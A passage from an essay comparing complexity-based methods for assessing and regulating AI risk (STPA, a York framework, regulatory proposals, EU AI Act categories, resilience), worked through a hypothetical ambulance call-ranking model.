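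The main difference between the methods is that STPA starts with a loss and an action that someone controls, while the map starts with what people may learn. McDermid and colleagues consider Leveson's theory arguably better suited to control failures in technical systems, though analysts can also use it to study managers and regulators. They add that established safety methods typically don't consider how a system's goals, structure and surroundings change over time. That is a little unfair to Leveson, who has long argued that organisations drift towards danger under pressure to save money. But an STPA diagram alone does not show how many exaggerated calls the service can absorb, so the simulation is still useful.

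*Safer Complex Systems* covers more ground in less detail. McDermid and his colleagues at the University of York wrote it for Engineering X, a programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. Their framework has three layers: governance, management, and the technical system with the tasks people do. In each layer, the analyst looks for six things: causes of complexity, its consequences, the system-wide failures that may follow, design precautions, operating precautions, and factors that make the problems worse.

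For the ambulance service, the analyst would list the transfer of risk from care-home patients to the public as one consequence, and an unfair distribution of risk as the resulting failure. The precautions would be simulation during design and monitoring during operation. High staff turnover might make both less effective, because new handlers would not know how the rankings used to look.

The framework helps people notice when managers or regulators have contributed to a problem that looks technical, but it would not produce the simulation. McDermid and colleagues call it "descriptive" and say its parts need more explicit links before anyone can use it to predict risk. The framework also defines harm as injury or damage to health, so the honest care home's complaint would count only if a patient suffered such harm.

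### Three proposals for regulators

An ambulance service can assess its own case, but it cannot set rules for its supplier or for hospitals elsewhere. Three documents propose what governments should do, but none has legal force. Sanyal and colleagues wrote a working paper that an Indian government council published but did not endorse. Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, wrote an academic paper. Paz's single-author white paper contains no test data.

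Sanyal and colleagues propose partitions between AI systems to stop failures from spreading, regardless of how risky each system seems. Besides the human overrides and clear liability described earlier, they want several qualified people to agree before AI takes a high-risk action. Developers would open their core algorithms to outside experts and publish factsheets about training data and known limitations. A specialist regulator would keep a national register of algorithms and another of unexpected events.

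As with liability, they take financial regulation as their model, including its audits, trading pauses and dedicated supervisors. They write that this approach has proved effective through decades of turmoil, though the market crises of 2010 and 2020 showed that its record is more mixed. They concede that nothing in finance is comparable to AI that improves itself.

Kolt and colleagues see timing as the main problem, because by the time regulators understand an AI system's effects, it may be too late to limit them. They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. Regulators should therefore be able to act early and on a large scale, revise their rules as they learn, and accept less evidence when harm could spread quickly. For example, they might tighten a safety standard after a test's interim results, without waiting for the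 final report.

Paz argues that a regulation changes the system it governs, so its makers should treat it as an experiment. They would simulate it first, plan from the start how to withdraw it, and judge it by its effects on people instead of by how many companies comply. In the ambulance case, a regulator might require services to reach 90% of top-band patients within eight minutes. Under Paz's approach, the regulator would try to find out how managers would respond to the rule before applying it to the whole country.

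### The case against risk categories, and the reply

All three documents criticise laws that sort AI systems into classes of risk. Sanyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can classify the risks of unpredictable systems. Paz adds that companies design their products around the classes. In his hypothetical example, a regulator requires audits for high-risk hiring and lending systems. Companies respond by splitting each decision among several programs, none of which counts as high-risk on its own. Auditors find nothing wrong with any single program, but the combination still discriminates. Small companies leave the market because they cannot afford to comply.

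Paz says this pattern recurs but gives no real example. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves some room for it by exempting certain systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. However, a system on the Act's high-risk list stays high-risk if it profiles people, as software that screens job applicants usually does.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the Act's definition of "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, largely ignores the unpredictable, cascading harms of connected systems. The definition refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. The objection has some force, but the definition also covers a significant impact on the European market that results from a model's reach. For high-risk systems such as the ambulance model, the Act separately requires providers to evaluate new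 risks revealed by monitoring data.

Limiting legal duties to foreseeable effects also fits the earlier point that ignorance is blameworthy only if someone could and should have known better. But what counts as foreseeable can change, so the same legal test can become stricter as assessment improves. Once ambulance services routinely map how callers respond, for example, a service that never considered care homes can hardly say that their behaviour was unforeseeable.

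The main argument for categories is legal certainty. Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, write that laws alone cannot cope with complex systems, partly because laws need predictability, evidence of causes and precedent. But a supplier needs to know which rules apply before it spends two years building a product, and a patient needs to know which rule a service has broken.

The Act's high-risk list also depends less on prediction than its critics suggest. It explicitly includes AI that ranks emergency calls. Legislators did not need to foresee how care homes would respond, only to know that a mistake could kill someone. Such a category identifies which systems need close examination, and the map can then help with that examination.

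Finally, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. Kolt and colleagues accept this but find it unclear what information would lead to a change in the list. The Act names factors to consider, such as how widely people use a system and whether they can reverse its effects, but it doesn't say how much evidence is enough. Kolt and colleagues don't think this openness is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every case will fail in the cases they miss.

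### What partitions and overrides cost

Partitions can stop a failure from spreading, but they also stop the separated parts of a system from helping each other. Suppose two neighbouring ambulance services each have five spare ambulances, and on any evening each independently needs either two or eight, with equal probability. If they stay separate, at least one runs short on 75% of evenings. If they share all ten, they run short on only 25%. Sharing requires a link between their dispatch systems, which a strict partition would forbid.

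A narrower link could keep most of the benefit. The services might share only the number of free ambulances, and either could cut the connection and keep working alone. This seems better than separating all systems regardless of risk. Kolt and colleagues also treat the degree of connection as central to a system's danger, which would justify stronger partitions in some places than in others.

If the supplier published exactly how the model ranks calls, outside experts could find its mistakes, but care homes could also learn which words to use without trial and error. Showing the details to auditors and publishing only the results would avoid most of this problem. The register of unexpected events doesn't have this drawback, provided it leaves out the exact wording. A service that discovered what care homes were doing could use the register to warn every other service that uses a similar model.

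Overrides work only if staff know what to do and have time to do it. A nurse who spends six minutes on each of the 200 daily calls would need 20 hours a day, and requiring two nurses to agree would double the nursing time. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait six minutes. The call handlers would also need regular practice at ranking calls by hand.

A British power cut in August 2019 shows what happens when there are too few skilled people. According to Judge and Elahi, the transmission network responded to a lightning strike as its engineers intended, and more than a million customers lost power for about 45 minutes. The disturbance also tripped the control systems on 60 commuter trains, half of which could not restart until a technician arrived. Railway companies cancelled 371 services, and major London stations closed for several hours on a Friday evening.

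Kolt and colleagues doubt that manual oversight can work across very many users and think automated oversight may become necessary despite its faults. This conflicts with Sanyal and colleagues' emphasis on human approval. The ambulance case suggests dividing the work between software and nurses. Software can count top-band calls every hour, which no nurse has time to do. But it might miss a caller's exaggeration, because a second model given the same words could reach the same wrong conclusion, whereas a nurse can ask the caller another question.

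### When to act early, and who revises the rules

Kolt and colleagues base their case for early action on how costs grow. The cost of delay can multiply, while the cost of a precaution often only adds up. Suppose that a fault in a new dispatch model would harm one patient in the first week and twice as many in each later week as more services adopt it. Pausing the model would cost five patients a week the benefit of faster help. If *p* is the probability that the fault exists and it takes *n* weeks to find out, pausing does less harm when

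$$p\,(2^n - 1) > 5n$$

If the investigation takes six weeks, waiting could harm 63 patients and pausing would harm 30, so a pause is worthwhile if the fault is at least about 48% likely. If it takes ten weeks, the figures are 1,023 and 50, and a probability of 5% is enough. If the fault harms a steady one patient a week, a pause is never worthwhile.

The conclusion depends on whether the harm multiplies, which is hard to know in the first weeks. Growth also stops once every service has the model. A regulator who assumes exponential growth whenever a system is complex would pause many useful products unnecessarily. An early rule can also become permanent, because companies invest in complying with it and then oppose any change. Paz recognises this danger and recommends caution with the first rules for important infrastructure.

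Rules that officials can revise easily have the opposite weakness, because a new government can remove them quickly, whether or not anyone has learned anything new since they were written. Kolt and colleagues list the October 2023 US executive order on AI among frameworks that can adapt, and note that President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to influence the rules. Judge and Elahi list regulatory capture and gaps in knowledge between industry and regulators among the weaknesses that complexity can amplify. In the ambulance case, the supplier has the best data on its model. It might report that the 35% warning level causes too many false alarms and propose 40%, then make the same argument a year later and propose 45%. Each change could sound reasonable, but after two years the warning would come when most of the spare capacity had gone.

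The regulator could reduce this risk by saying in advance who may propose a change and what evidence they must publish. It could also make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. These limits would delay some good revisions and restrict the wide discretion that Kolt and colleagues favour, but a regulator that never has to say what evidence would change its mind is easier to persuade in private.

### Resilience without complexity theory

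Several of these authors want systems that can recover from surprises as well as prevent failures. McDermid and colleagues call the ability to cope with foreseen events *robustness* and the ability to absorb unforeseeable ones *resilience*. They count a system as resilient if it loses some capacity but stays safe, as British air traffic control did when part of it failed in December 2014. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, 2025) draws on complexity science to argue that resilience should be a core principle in the design of institutions that govern AI.

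The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar recommendation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) without relying on the concept of a complex adaptive system. They expect AI to change society gradually, over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across many possible futures, because experts disagree deeply about AI's dangers. They doubt that anyone can reliably assess most risks before people use a system, so they put more weight on limiting damage and recovering from it. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure.

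If we can defend resilience on such ordinary grounds, its appeal is weak evidence for complexity theory. In the ambulance case, for example, if the service could reach 80 patients a day quickly instead of 60, no urgent patient would wait longer in any row of the simulation, and nobody would need to know why the top band had grown. The extra ambulances would also help after a motorway crash.

But 20 more quick responses a day would probably cost far more than four hours of a nurse's time. Without the map, the managers might never consider using the nurse. They might also mistake the growing top band for a real rise in illness and keep buying ambulances while care homes continued to change their wording. The concept seems most useful for deciding where a limited budget will do the most good.

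### Do complexity-based methods work better?

The best-known evidence comes from healthcare and has little to do with AI. In *Do complexity-informed health interventions work?* (2016), Julii Brainard and Paul Hunter looked for health service projects that explicitly drew on complexity science and reported results for patients or for how staff worked. They analysed 22 projects from Britain, Canada and the United States. Most brought people together to solve a problem, and many reported very good results.

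The review still could not show that complexity theory had made the difference. Some projects measured success only by people's opinions. Reports often left out unintended consequences, even though complexity theory predicts them. Getting nurses, doctors and managers to discuss a problem may also help even if no one mentions complex systems. To separate the effect of the theory from that of the discussion, researchers would have to compare such a project with an equally collaborative one that did not use the theory.

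More recently, Paz developed a framework for studying why engineering students drop out, using records that follow students over several years. It treats dropping out as a result of how students, course requirements and economic shocks interact. For example, a student who fails one required course may have to postpone a sequence of later ones, so a teachers' strike can do more lasting damage where requirements are rigid.

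Paz argues that the lessons transfer to AI because both fields have feedback, adaptation and the other features of complex systems. These shared features are a reason to try the same methods on AI, but only a trial could show whether they work there. Epidemics and stock markets both have feedback, for example, but vaccines help only with epidemics. Paz himself writes that comparable evidence is largely absent from AI governance, because the rules are too new and the data too fragmented.

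None of the three proposals reports a direct test on AI. Kolt and colleagues leave the study of their risk thresholds in specific settings to future work, and McDermid and colleagues say their framework is not yet a validated method. The case for these methods therefore rests on argument, on simulations and on examples that analysts understood after the event.

One inexpensive test would use AI systems that have been in service for several years. Researchers could give two teams only the documents that existed on the day each system launched. One team would write a risk register, and the other would also build a map and a simulation in the same number of working days. The researchers would then compare each team's warnings with what happened. They should also count false alarms, because a team that lists 200 possible feedback loops will probably include the right one, but an ambulance service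 could not monitor them all.
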